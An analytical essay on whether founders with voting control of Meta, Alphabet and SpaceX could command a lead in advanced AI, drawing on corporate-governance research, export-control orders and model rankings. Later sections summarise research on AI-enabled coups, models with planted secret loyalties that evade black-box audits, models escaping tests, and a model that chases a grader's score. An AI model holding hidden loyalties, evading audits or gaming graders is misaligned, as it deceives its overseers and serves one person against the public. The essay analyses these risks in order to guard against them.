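On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from six companies, including Meta, Google and xAI, signed a one-page accord on AI safety. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of directors to oversee both. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord contains no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge, and does not name the auditors or specify what they must test.

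In early December, officials and the companies agreed that the companies would form the team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and aim to have the committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

The founders do not formally appoint these committees, but they can remove a member who becomes inconvenient, as they can any other director. The company hires and pays the auditor, who can report a problem to the committee but cannot stop a training run.

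The accord could still help, because an auditor and several directors would know about a dangerous result that might otherwise stay between a founder and a few engineers. They could warn the full board or resign in public. To do so within days, they would need test results as they came in, since a committee that met four times a year would often learn of them too late.

### Orders that work within hours

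The clearest example of a fast outside check is the American government's action against Anthropic, which has no controlling founder. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, the company received an order under export-control law to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that evening.

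The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in hacking. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

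The order also influenced OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request. It got approval for a wider release about two weeks later. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that developers now effectively need permission to release a model, although Congress has passed no law requiring it. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but these events support its argument.

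A founder's voting control would not protect him from such an order. Breaking export-control law can lead to a long prison sentence, including for the engineers who keep the system running. Many engineers who would obey Musk over SpaceX's board would probably not be willing to go to prison for him.

An export-control order restricts who may use a model, but American staff could still train it and use it for research. Barring foreign researchers would slow an AI laboratory badly today, but much less if AI systems were doing most of the research. Officials also have to know that a model exists before they can restrict it. They knew about Fable 5 because Anthropic had released it to the public.

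Politics may decide who receives these orders. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, and in February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using them. Some observers saw the June order as further punishment, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Five months later, Trump intervened to save the job of Nvidia's chief executive. A founder on good terms with the White House might therefore have little to fear, and the government would be reluctant to cripple SpaceX because it needs the company's rockets.

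Congress is considering more direct powers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)). The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophes.

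The internal-use clause of the FRONTIER Act would fill the biggest gap, because it could stop a founder who never released his model. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and one of the bill's two authors is already rewriting it to require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Trump would have to sign the bill unless two-thirds of each house voted to override his veto. If it became law, the power to stop a founder would belong to a secretary whom the president can dismiss.

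## The arguments for and against founder control

Few people could stop an order from Musk or Zuckerberg in time. Some legal scholars think a founder should have that kind of freedom, but they defended it for ordinary businesses, where a founder's mistakes mostly cost investors money.

### A founder who can't prove he is right

Henry Ford lost two car companies before he founded Ford Motor Company, which he insisted on controlling. Investors controlled the first company and shut it down because they wanted to sell cars immediately, while Ford wanted to perfect the design. Investors at the second replaced him with Henry Leland, who renamed the company Cadillac and successfully produced the car Ford had designed.

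*Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (Goshen and Hamdani, 2016) explains why founders want voting control. A founder may believe in a plan but be unable to prove to others that it will work, because explaining it fully would help competitors or because he has little to offer except his own conviction. When his product is late, investors can't tell whether he is incompetent, unlucky or nearly there. Investors who can dismiss him will sometimes end a good project. If his votes prevent that and he turns out to be right, investors share the profits in proportion to their stakes.

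The founders make much the same argument. Page and Brin wrote in their 2011 letter that Google took more than three years to ship its first Android phone, and that Android took another three to reach critical mass. Adams and Ferreira (2026) write in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* that when Musk worried about being ousted from Tesla, he was thinking of "asinine recommendations" from ISS and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise funds how to vote.

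Ford's story is weaker evidence for founder control than it seems, since Cadillac succeeded without him. Goshen and Hamdani accept that founders can be wrong, and they don't think dual-class shares are the best way to protect them. They prefer a founder to hold most of the votes by owning most of the stock, so that he loses a lot if he is wrong. None of the four founders owns most of his company's stock, though Musk comes closest, with 40% to 46% of SpaceX.

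### Old founders and small stakes

In 2016 Sumner Redstone, aged 93, controlled the media company Viacom. Other investors owned about 90% of the company but had no say in who ran it. A lawsuit alleged that Redstone could no longer walk, read or speak coherently, but the two sides settled before a court could rule on whether he was competent.

*The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2017) cites Redstone to show what can happen when a founder's extra votes never expire. Even a brilliant founder may become a worse leader over several decades, or leave control to a less capable heir. Bebchuk and Kastiel don't expect founders to give up their votes voluntarily. If equal voting would make a company $10 billion more valuable, a founder with a 10% stake would gain $1 billion, but he would refuse if control was worth more than that to him.

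Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019), in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, express this problem as a formula. Suppose a founder owns a fraction a of the company, and a decision would cost the company L but give him a private benefit worth B. He comes out ahead if

aL < B, or L < B/a

A private benefit is something the founder gains and the other shareholders don't, such as a good deal for another of his companies, prestige, or a chance to change the world in a way he favors. The table shows how much harm to the company a founder could accept for a benefit he values at $100 million. The first two rows are Bebchuk and Kastiel's examples.

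| Founder | Economic stake | Loss to the company at which he breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Example | 25% | $400 million |
| Example | 5% | $2 billion |
| Zuckerberg | 13.5% | About $740 million |
| Musk at SpaceX, without performance shares | 40% | About $250 million |
| Musk, if he sold down to the least that lets him choose most directors | 2.9% | About $3.4 billion |

Musk has the most votes of the four but also, for now, a strong financial reason to be careful.

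The article discloses that Bebchuk had submitted an expert report in the lawsuit over Facebook's 2016 share plan, but that does not affect the arithmetic, which is sound. B, the founder's benefit, is much harder to value when it is power over very advanced AI. If a founder valued that power at more than his whole fortune, no economic stake would restrain him.

### What happened at other dual-class companies

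Researchers usually compare companies by Tobin's q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) compiled a list of American dual-class companies and found that q was higher where insiders had a bigger economic stake and lower where they had more votes. The data covered 1995 to 2002, when insiders at these companies held on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the stock.

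The kind of founder who demands extra votes may also run a different kind of company, so this does not prove that votes reduce value. Gompers and his colleagues tried to address this problem by using traits that predict dual-class shares but should not otherwise affect value, such as a company bearing a person's name. The estimates stayed similar but became less certain. Adams and Ferreira point out that the effect of votes lost nearly all its statistical significance, while the effect of economic stakes mostly kept it. They also doubt the method, because a founder's family is probably still involved in a company that bears his name, and that could affect its value directly. The evidence that a large economic stake raises value is therefore stronger than the evidence that extra votes reduce it.

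Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste (2024) studied how the effect changes as companies age. According to Adams and Ferreira, the three researchers matched 563 dual-class companies that went public between 1980 and 2019 with similar companies whose shares had equal votes. At the end of the first year, the dual-class companies had an average q of 3.20, against 2.81 for the others, a premium of about 14%. The premium lasted until the sixth year. From the seventh year, the dual-class companies had a q about 0.2 lower than their matches.

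Only companies where a founder younger than 49 held a top job had the early premium. The later discount was concentrated in companies where the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their economic stake had widened, as Bebchuk and Kastiel would predict.

Kim and Michaely found a similar decline in a sample of 920 companies. They also found that when companies announced a move to equal votes, the shares of those listed for more than about twelve years rose by 4.4% on average, while the shares of younger companies didn't change.

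Belgium's parliament abolished dual-class shares in 1934, a rare case of a government imposing equal votes on every company. Moortgat and colleagues (2025) found that investors welcomed this at companies that had added extra votes later, but not at those that had started with them. However, the abolition affected every dual-class company at once, so its effect is hard to separate from that of other news that week.

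Adams and Ferreira consider the evidence as a whole inconclusive. In their data on 3,290 companies that went public from 2000 to 2025, they found no sign that chief executives of dual-class companies stayed in office longer. They also describe models in which dual-class shares make it easier to replace a founder, because a buyer needs fewer shares to take control. This route to replacing a founder would not work well at Meta, because Zuckerberg's shares would lose their extra votes as soon as an outsider bought them.

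These averages are a poor guide to the three AI companies. Meta and Alphabet have been public for 14 and 22 years, which puts them in the older group that trades at a discount, yet both have become very valuable. SpaceX is new to the stock market, but Musk was 54 when it listed, older than the founders whose companies had the early premium. The gap between votes and economic stake is also far wider than usual. Zuckerberg's is 47 percentage points, compared with an average of 23 after eight years in Cremers' sample.

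The studies also measure the effect of founder control on shareholders, so a company that made its investors rich by releasing a dangerous model would count as well governed in their data until something went wrong.

### Freedom to pause, and freedom to race

Under Bebchuk and Kastiel's formula, a safety pause is much like a vanity project, because both cost the company money and give the founder something he wants. Suppose Zuckerberg canceled a model because he thought it was dangerous, and this cost Meta $10 billion. He would lose $1.35 billion himself, other shareholders would bear the rest, and nobody could dismiss him for it. A hired chief executive without a controlling founder behind him might lose his job, especially if a rival released a similar model and nothing bad happened.

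A controlling founder could also agree more easily to a joint slowdown. If competition law allowed it, Musk and Zuckerberg could commit their companies in one phone call without fearing an investor revolt. But either could break the agreement just as easily, and a pause among several leading developers works only if all of them keep to it.

The same freedom lets a founder race ahead when everybody around him advises against it. Zuckerberg's wrong forecast about AI agents led him to move thousands of people into new jobs. A company with a stronger board might have made the same mistake, but the board could then have overruled him. In a takeoff, a mistake could be irreversible, so founders being right on average would be little comfort. A single decision-maker is also an easier target, because a government, or an AI system good at manipulation, would need to persuade only one man.

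The founders' conduct in 2026 gives some evidence of how they use this freedom. When others called in September for the whole industry to slow down, Zuckerberg pointed to his delay of the Muse agent. That was a real delay, but it involved one product, and he has not said that he stopped any training for it.

Musk called for a pause in AI development in 2023 but started xAI anyway, and Brin has urged Google's staff to go faster. Founder control allows these men to be cautious, but they have mostly used it to catch up with competitors.

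### Whether other shareholders would be more careful

If founders lost their extra votes, control would pass to pension funds, asset managers, hedge funds and millions of individuals. Some of them would want the companies to move faster. *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) notes that hedge fund managers have strong incentives to take high risks, because much of their pay is a share of the profits they make for their clients. If Meta's shareholders had equal votes per share and the company withheld a finished model for safety reasons, a hedge fund could buy shares and campaign for the model's release. Tesla's shareholders already have equal votes per share, and they approved a pay plan that rewards Musk for delivering a million humanoid robots.

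At Meta, though, the investors who want equal votes have complained that AI costs too much. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* reproduces their argument for the 2026 proposal. Its only complaint about AI concerns Meta's loss of $214 billion in market value in October 2025, after investors were alarmed by "uncontrolled AI spending". With equal votes, the investors behind the proposal might have slowed Meta's AI work by cutting its budget, but they would have done so to save money and would have had no reason to continue once AI became profitable.

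Proposals about AI give a more direct test. At Meta's and Alphabet's 2026 meetings, five requests for reports or better oversight won between about 9% and 38% of the vote, excluding insiders' votes. None asked a company to delay a model, so nobody knows how shareholders would vote on that, but their limited support for milder measures makes support for a delay seem less likely.

One good reason to think that equal votes could still make AI safer is that large index funds own shares in almost every big listed company, including rival AI developers. These funds gain little when one developer beats another, and would lose heavily if an AI disaster damaged the whole economy. The funds could in principle press all these developers to slow down together, which no single founder can do. The low support for the AI proposals suggests that few of these funds think this way yet.

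### An expiry date for the extra votes

Bebchuk and Kastiel would let a company go public with dual-class shares but end the extra votes after ten or fifteen years, unless a majority of the shareholders unconnected to the founder voted to extend them. The Council of Institutional Investors prefers a seven-year limit. The last column shows the proportion of votes the founders would have if each of their current shares carried one vote.

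| Company | Went public | After 7 years | After 10 years | After 15 years | Founders' votes at one per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 2004 | 2011 | 2014 | 2019 | About 11% |
| Meta | 2012 | 2019 | 2022 | 2027 | About 13.5% |
| SpaceX | 2026 | 2033 | 2036 | 2041 | Up to 46% |

An expiry date would therefore have more effect at Alphabet and Meta than at SpaceX. If Musk kept 46% of the votes, holders of more than 85% of the other shares would have to vote against him to defeat him, and many shareholders never vote.

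Many companies already have a sunset on the founder's extra votes, but Kim and Michaely found that most are ineffective. Typically the extra votes end only when the founder sells or transfers enough shares, so he decides whether they end. Kim and Michaely suggest a limit based on age, or a regular vote in which the other shareholders can end the arrangement.

Defenders of permanent extra votes reply that investors knew the terms when they bought their shares. That is true, but terms that made sense when a company went public may not make sense twenty years later, and the founder has little reason to change them. A more serious objection to restricting these votes is that founders might keep their companies private, as Musk did with xAI at first. The founder of a private AI developer would be just as powerful, and the public would know less about the company.

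It is also unclear who would impose an expiry date on founder control at these three companies. Zuckerberg refused one in 2026, and Meta cannot adopt one without his votes. The Council asked American stock exchanges in 2018 to require expiry dates at newly listed dual-class companies, but SpaceX listed eight years later without one. Even if the exchanges adopted a rule for new listings, it would not affect companies that are already public.

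Seven years is also a long time in AI, and a founder who knew he would lose control in 2033 might hurry to build the most powerful system he could before then. He would still have some influence afterward. *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) argues that famous chief executives have great power over their boards even without formal control, and Musk's position at Tesla supports this.

Musk's 2024 request for 25% of Tesla's votes suggests a different limit, a 25% cap on any founder's votes. He described that share as "not so much that I could control the company, even if I go bonkers", according to *SpaceX said to weigh dual-class IPO shares to empower Musk* (Gould and Ludlow, 2026). This cap would restrain him at SpaceX much more than an expiry date would. He could still keep his job through a bad year, but the other shareholders could remove him if enough of them agreed.

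Ending the extra votes when a founder dies or leaves is the easiest change to defend. Goshen and Hamdani support founder control because it protects a founder's vision, and an heir may not have one. Zuckerberg accepted a similar condition in 2016, so a founder might agree to it. But it would not limit the orders a founder gives while still in charge.

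## Whether a takeoff lead would belong to the founder

Voting control would give a founder command of a takeoff lead only if three conditions held. His company would have to be ahead of other developers when AI systems began to speed up AI research. It would then have to keep that lead, without losing it to a rival, a thief or a government. Its staff and AI systems would also have to carry out his orders.

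Suppose, for illustration, that a company has a 30% chance of leading, that its lead would then have a 40% chance of lasting and staying inside the company, and that staff and AI systems would then have a 60% chance of obeying the founder. The chance of all three is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 7.2%. If the company already had the lead, the chance that the founder would command it would be 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%.

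Each number has to be the probability given that the earlier conditions hold, because the conditions are connected. A very fast takeoff would make a lead harder to catch and give staff less time to organize a refusal, so an estimate of the chance that staff would obey in an ordinary year would probably be too low.

### Google near the front, Meta and xAI behind

Of the three companies, only Google had models that were consistently close to the best in November 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score, the Intelligence Index. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on 17 November, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The website Arena ranks models by the votes of people who compare two anonymous answers and choose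 the better one. The Arena rankings below come from *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a summary of the week of 23 to 29 November by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

| Company | Best score on the Intelligence Index | Arena, all subjects | Arena, coding of web interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65 | 5th | 1st |
| OpenAI | 62 | Outside the top ten | 6th |
| Google | 60 | 1st | 4th |
| Meta | Below the top six in October | 4th | Outside the top ten |
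| xAI | Below the top six in October | Outside the top ten | 29th |

Google's margin with Arena's voters is tiny. The scores work like chess ratings. If one model is d points ahead of another, voters should prefer it with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Gemini 4 Carbon is 20 points ahead of Anthropic's best model, so its answer should win about 53% of head-to-head votes. In coding, Fable 5.2 is 183 points ahead of xAI's Grok 4.7 and should win about 74%.

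A takeoff depends on whether a model can do AI research, while user votes on models measure what people like. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) used 206 tasks from eleven fields, including AI that improves itself. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall and called Google's Gemini 4 Neon an impressive improvement but still overrated.

Meta's rank depends heavily on the measure. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current version of its index in October, Meta's Muse Wonder beat every other model on one of the nine tests. But Anthropic and OpenAI had the five highest overall scores, and Google had the sixth.

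xAI has fallen a long way in a few months. In March its best model was second with Arena's voters, only eight points behind Anthropic's, according to Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that publishes a yearly survey of AI. In August, Grok 4.6 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index. Musk predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models", as Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported. Grok 4.7 did nothing of the kind, which is a reason to discount his forecast that Grok 5 will overtake Anthropic's Opus 5.5 this winter. Still, a company that can drop this fast could presumably also climb back fast, especially with SpaceX's money.

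These rankings leave out models that developers use only internally. If a company's private model had already begun to speed up its research, the company could have a takeoff lead that no public ranking would show.

### Leads that last two weeks

On 28 October Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon and said it ranked first on the Intelligence Index with a score of 59, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took first place with 65 when it was released on 9 November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Google's lead lasted twelve days. Page and Brin need about three weeks to start replacing Alphabet's directors, so they could not have used their votes to take charge of the lead before it ended.

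On 31 March 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set a record on the research group Epoch AI's index of model ability. OpenAI's o3 beat that record on 16 April, although the two scores' margins of error overlapped.

In a takeoff that made research ten times as fast, a twelve-day lead would equal about four months of progress at today's pace. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by roughly that much since January 2026. Customers notice a gap of that size, but it hasn't let anyone dominate the industry.

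Whether a lead grows depends on how progress speeds up. If two developers improve at the same constant percentage rate, the ratio between them stays the same. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if the growth rate itself keeps rising, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger, even when both developers follow the same growth path.

A made-up formula shows why. Let a developer's capability be 1/m, where m is the number of months until its progress hits some physical limit. If the follower is two months behind and has m months left, the leader has m − 2 and is m / (m − 2) times as capable.

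| Months left for the follower | Months left for the leader | Leader's capability compared with the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 22 | 1.09 times |
| 6 | 4 | 1.5 times |
| 4 | 2 | 2 times |
| 3 | 1 | 3 times |

The gap in capability changes even though the gap in time stays the same. Real AI research may not follow a curve like this for long, since chips and electricity take time to produce. The same paper suggests that a company could get around this and make a temporary lead permanent by buying up chips, minerals or sites for power plants before others understood how valuable they were.

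Rivals can also copy a better model by training their own on its answers, which doesn't require access to its weights. In August OpenAI planned to stop supplying its models to Cursor, the coding company that SpaceX bought, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would obey its terms. It dropped the plan in December after SpaceX accepted stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). A leader could prevent this kind of copying by keeping its best model private, but it would lose the revenue from selling it. Someone could still steal the private model's weights, and researchers could take what they knew to a rival.

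FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Google, xAI and Meta have large fleets of their own computers, while OpenAI and Anthropic rely on other companies' machines. No outside provider could therefore end a lead at Google by shutting off its computers. Musk, however, has rented many of his to Anthropic under a contract that neither side can leave before April 2027. If Grok 5 gave him a lead this winter, Anthropic would still be using some of his data centers.

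The government could end a founder's lead faster than any rival could. In June it took Anthropic's best models off the market within hours, and it could go further by taking over a project. The founder would then lose the lead, possibly to a president.

### AI that replaces the people who could refuse

Anyone who wanted to seize a country illegally has needed many helpers. Soldiers had to surround the parliament, officials had to keep the state running, and any of them could refuse or warn the other side. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the need for these helpers by doing their jobs. They think a very small group, or even one person, could then stage a coup in an established democracy.

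"AI-Enabled Coups", a 2025 paper, describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. In one, a leader openly replaces people with AI systems that obey only him. The paper is mainly about governments and armies, but the argument applies well to a company. Musk could dismiss even the only engineers who knew how to operate a system if Grok could operate it instead.

Another route is a secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve everyone but covertly works for one person. For example, military robots might pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Because software can be copied, the conspirator would not have to recruit accomplices one at a time. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of the debate, explains that a few compromised systems could supply an entire AI workforce. In its summary of the coup argument, the leaders of AI projects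 are the people most likely to attempt this, particularly once AI has replaced their employees.

The remaining route is exclusive access. A leader could keep the strongest systems for himself and use them for hacking, persuasion, weapons design or strategy until nobody could resist him. Developers already restrict some models. In testing, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, PYMNTS reported, and OpenAI now offers it only to approved security customers. Anthropic likewise requires verification for Mythos 5.2, according to International Business Times UK. Releasing such tools to everyone would help criminals, but restricting them gives some people inside the company abilities that outsiders lack.

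A founder could take command of his company's lead in AI without anything like a coup. Zuckerberg could replace Meta's engineers with AI systems that follow his orders, and as long as he obeyed employment law, this would be an ordinary business decision. A hired chief executive could do the same, but his board could dismiss him before he finished. Voting control makes a founder much harder to stop lawfully.

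Using the lead to rule a country would be far harder. A company has no army, so its founder would need hidden control of the government's weapons or a force of his own. Musk has the best starting point because of SpaceX's defense contracts and his plans to build robots at Tesla, but neither gives him an army.

### Safeguards that a founder could remove

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to adopt and enforce rules against using AI to seize power, including rules that bind their own leaders. They argue that models should refuse to help with a coup no matter who asks, that auditors should check models for secret loyalties, and that several independent groups should have access to the strongest systems. They also want governments to supervise developers more closely, set rules for their own use of AI, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that a secret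 loyalty in one model would not compromise all of those systems.

These proposals are sensible, but several depend on the person they are supposed to restrain. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden tampering with models, warns that senior executives often have the authority to override security controls, can explain away unusual access, and will face unprecedented temptation during a sudden jump in AI capability. At Meta or SpaceX, the executive with that authority also controls the board that would have to investigate him.

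Auditors may not catch a secret loyalty by questioning a model from the outside. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that such audits seldom detected loyalties that researchers had planted in test models, although checking the training data worked well. An independent auditor at these companies would therefore need access to the training data, and the founder could refuse to grant it.

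Shared access to the strongest systems looks more promising. If independent directors, auditors and government officials had AI as good as the founder's, they could use it to look for hidden instructions or plan a response. They would need access early, since a founder who was already far ahead would have little reason to grant it. Zuckerberg has moved in the other direction by keeping the weights of Meta's best models private.

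### Doubts about the theory

The coup argument is about AI that nobody has built yet. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper on defense policy, concluded that AI did not yet appear to let small groups seriously threaten a nation's survival. It also reported no known AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. Models have improved considerably in the year since, especially at hacking, but the ability to find flaws in a browser is far short of the ability to defeat an army.

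Governments also have police, courts and soldiers, and they can cut off a data center's electricity. A founder with a six-month lead in AI research would still need to turn it into the means to resist them. Building factories, weapons or robots takes time and involves suppliers who might reveal what he is doing. Persuasion and hacking need less equipment, so he would probably try to influence officials rather than fight them. He might never have to break the law if the government depended on his AI as much as it now depends on SpaceX's rockets.

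The AI might not obey the founder or anyone else. Alongside the coup argument, *The three main doctrines* describes an "extinction doctrine", whose supporters think that AI far more capable than people may soon exist and could escape human control. If they are right, the lead would not belong to the founder for long. Using it to seize power could even make things worse, because he would have to give the AI great authority while removing the people who might have noticed that it was pursuing something else.

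In 2026, Meta's and Google's models entered other companies' systems during tests, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The models were working on tests that people had given them, so this falls well short of rebellion. But a developer that can't keep a model inside a test should not assume that the model will follow a founder's orders exactly.

One review of a rival company's model gives weaker evidence of the same problem in ordinary use. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi says GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. He thinks it pursues whatever an AI grader would score highly. If a founder's own model behaved this way, it might produce research that looked excellent to him but was wrong, and he would need good engineers to tell him so.

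A model might also refuse on principle if its developers had trained it to. A founder could order them to remove the refusal, but someone would have to carry out the order, and that would take longer than editing Grok's instructions did.

### Engineers who know first

Engineers will usually learn about a breakthrough before the founder does. They see the test results as they arrive, while he hears about them in a meeting or a message, perhaps after a manager has softened the bad parts. In a takeoff, a delay of a few days could be important. Engineers who distrusted him might use those days to warn the government or lock him out of the system.

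Employees might also take the lead for themselves. *AI Integrity* warns about employees with legitimate access who work for a foreign intelligence service, hold extreme views or bear a grudge. Suppose Musk secretly told an engineer to make Grok loyal to him. The engineer could make Grok loyal to the engineer instead, and Musk would have trouble finding out because the loyalty would be hidden from him too. The paper lists sophisticated secret loyalties among the more difficult attacks, so Musk would need a highly skilled engineer, and such engineers would also be the most able to deceive him.

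Colleagues give the founder some protection against an engineer who tampers with a model. The engineer has to hide it from others who work on the same code and has no good explanation if they notice, whereas a chief executive can tell them it is a confidential project. As AI takes over more of the engineering, there will be fewer colleagues to deceive, which helps both a disloyal engineer and a disloyal founder.

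### The four founders compared

These ratings are rough judgments based on how things stood in late 2026.

| Condition | Zuckerberg | Musk | Page and Brin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company leads | Possible | Unlikely soon | Most likely of the three |
| The lead lasts and stays inside | Uncertain | Uncertain, with many computers rented out | Uncertain, but Google has its own chips |
| Staff carry out the founder's orders | Likely | Likely | Doubtful if managers object |

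The founders most firmly in command run the companies with the weaker models. Musk would probably be the hardest of the four to stop, but his co-founders have left, so he has to rely on people who haven't worked at xAI for long. Zuckerberg depends more on one man, Alexandr Wang, to tell him what Meta's models can do.

At Google, Pichai and Kavukcuoglu would initially command a takeoff lead, and Page and Brin would have to act together to take control of it from them. Brin's work with the engineers could help the founders take control faster, but only if Page agreed.

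As AI takes over the engineers' work, control of a takeoff lead could depend on how the AI determines whom to obey. Suppose Google's systems took orders from whoever the board had appointed chief executive. Page and Brin's votes would then give them more power than they do today, because a new chief executive would not have to persuade reluctant engineers. If the systems obeyed Pichai personally, they would still obey him after the founders dismissed him. Musk has the opposite incentive at SpaceX, because an AI that obeyed him by name would keep obeying him even if he lost his votes.
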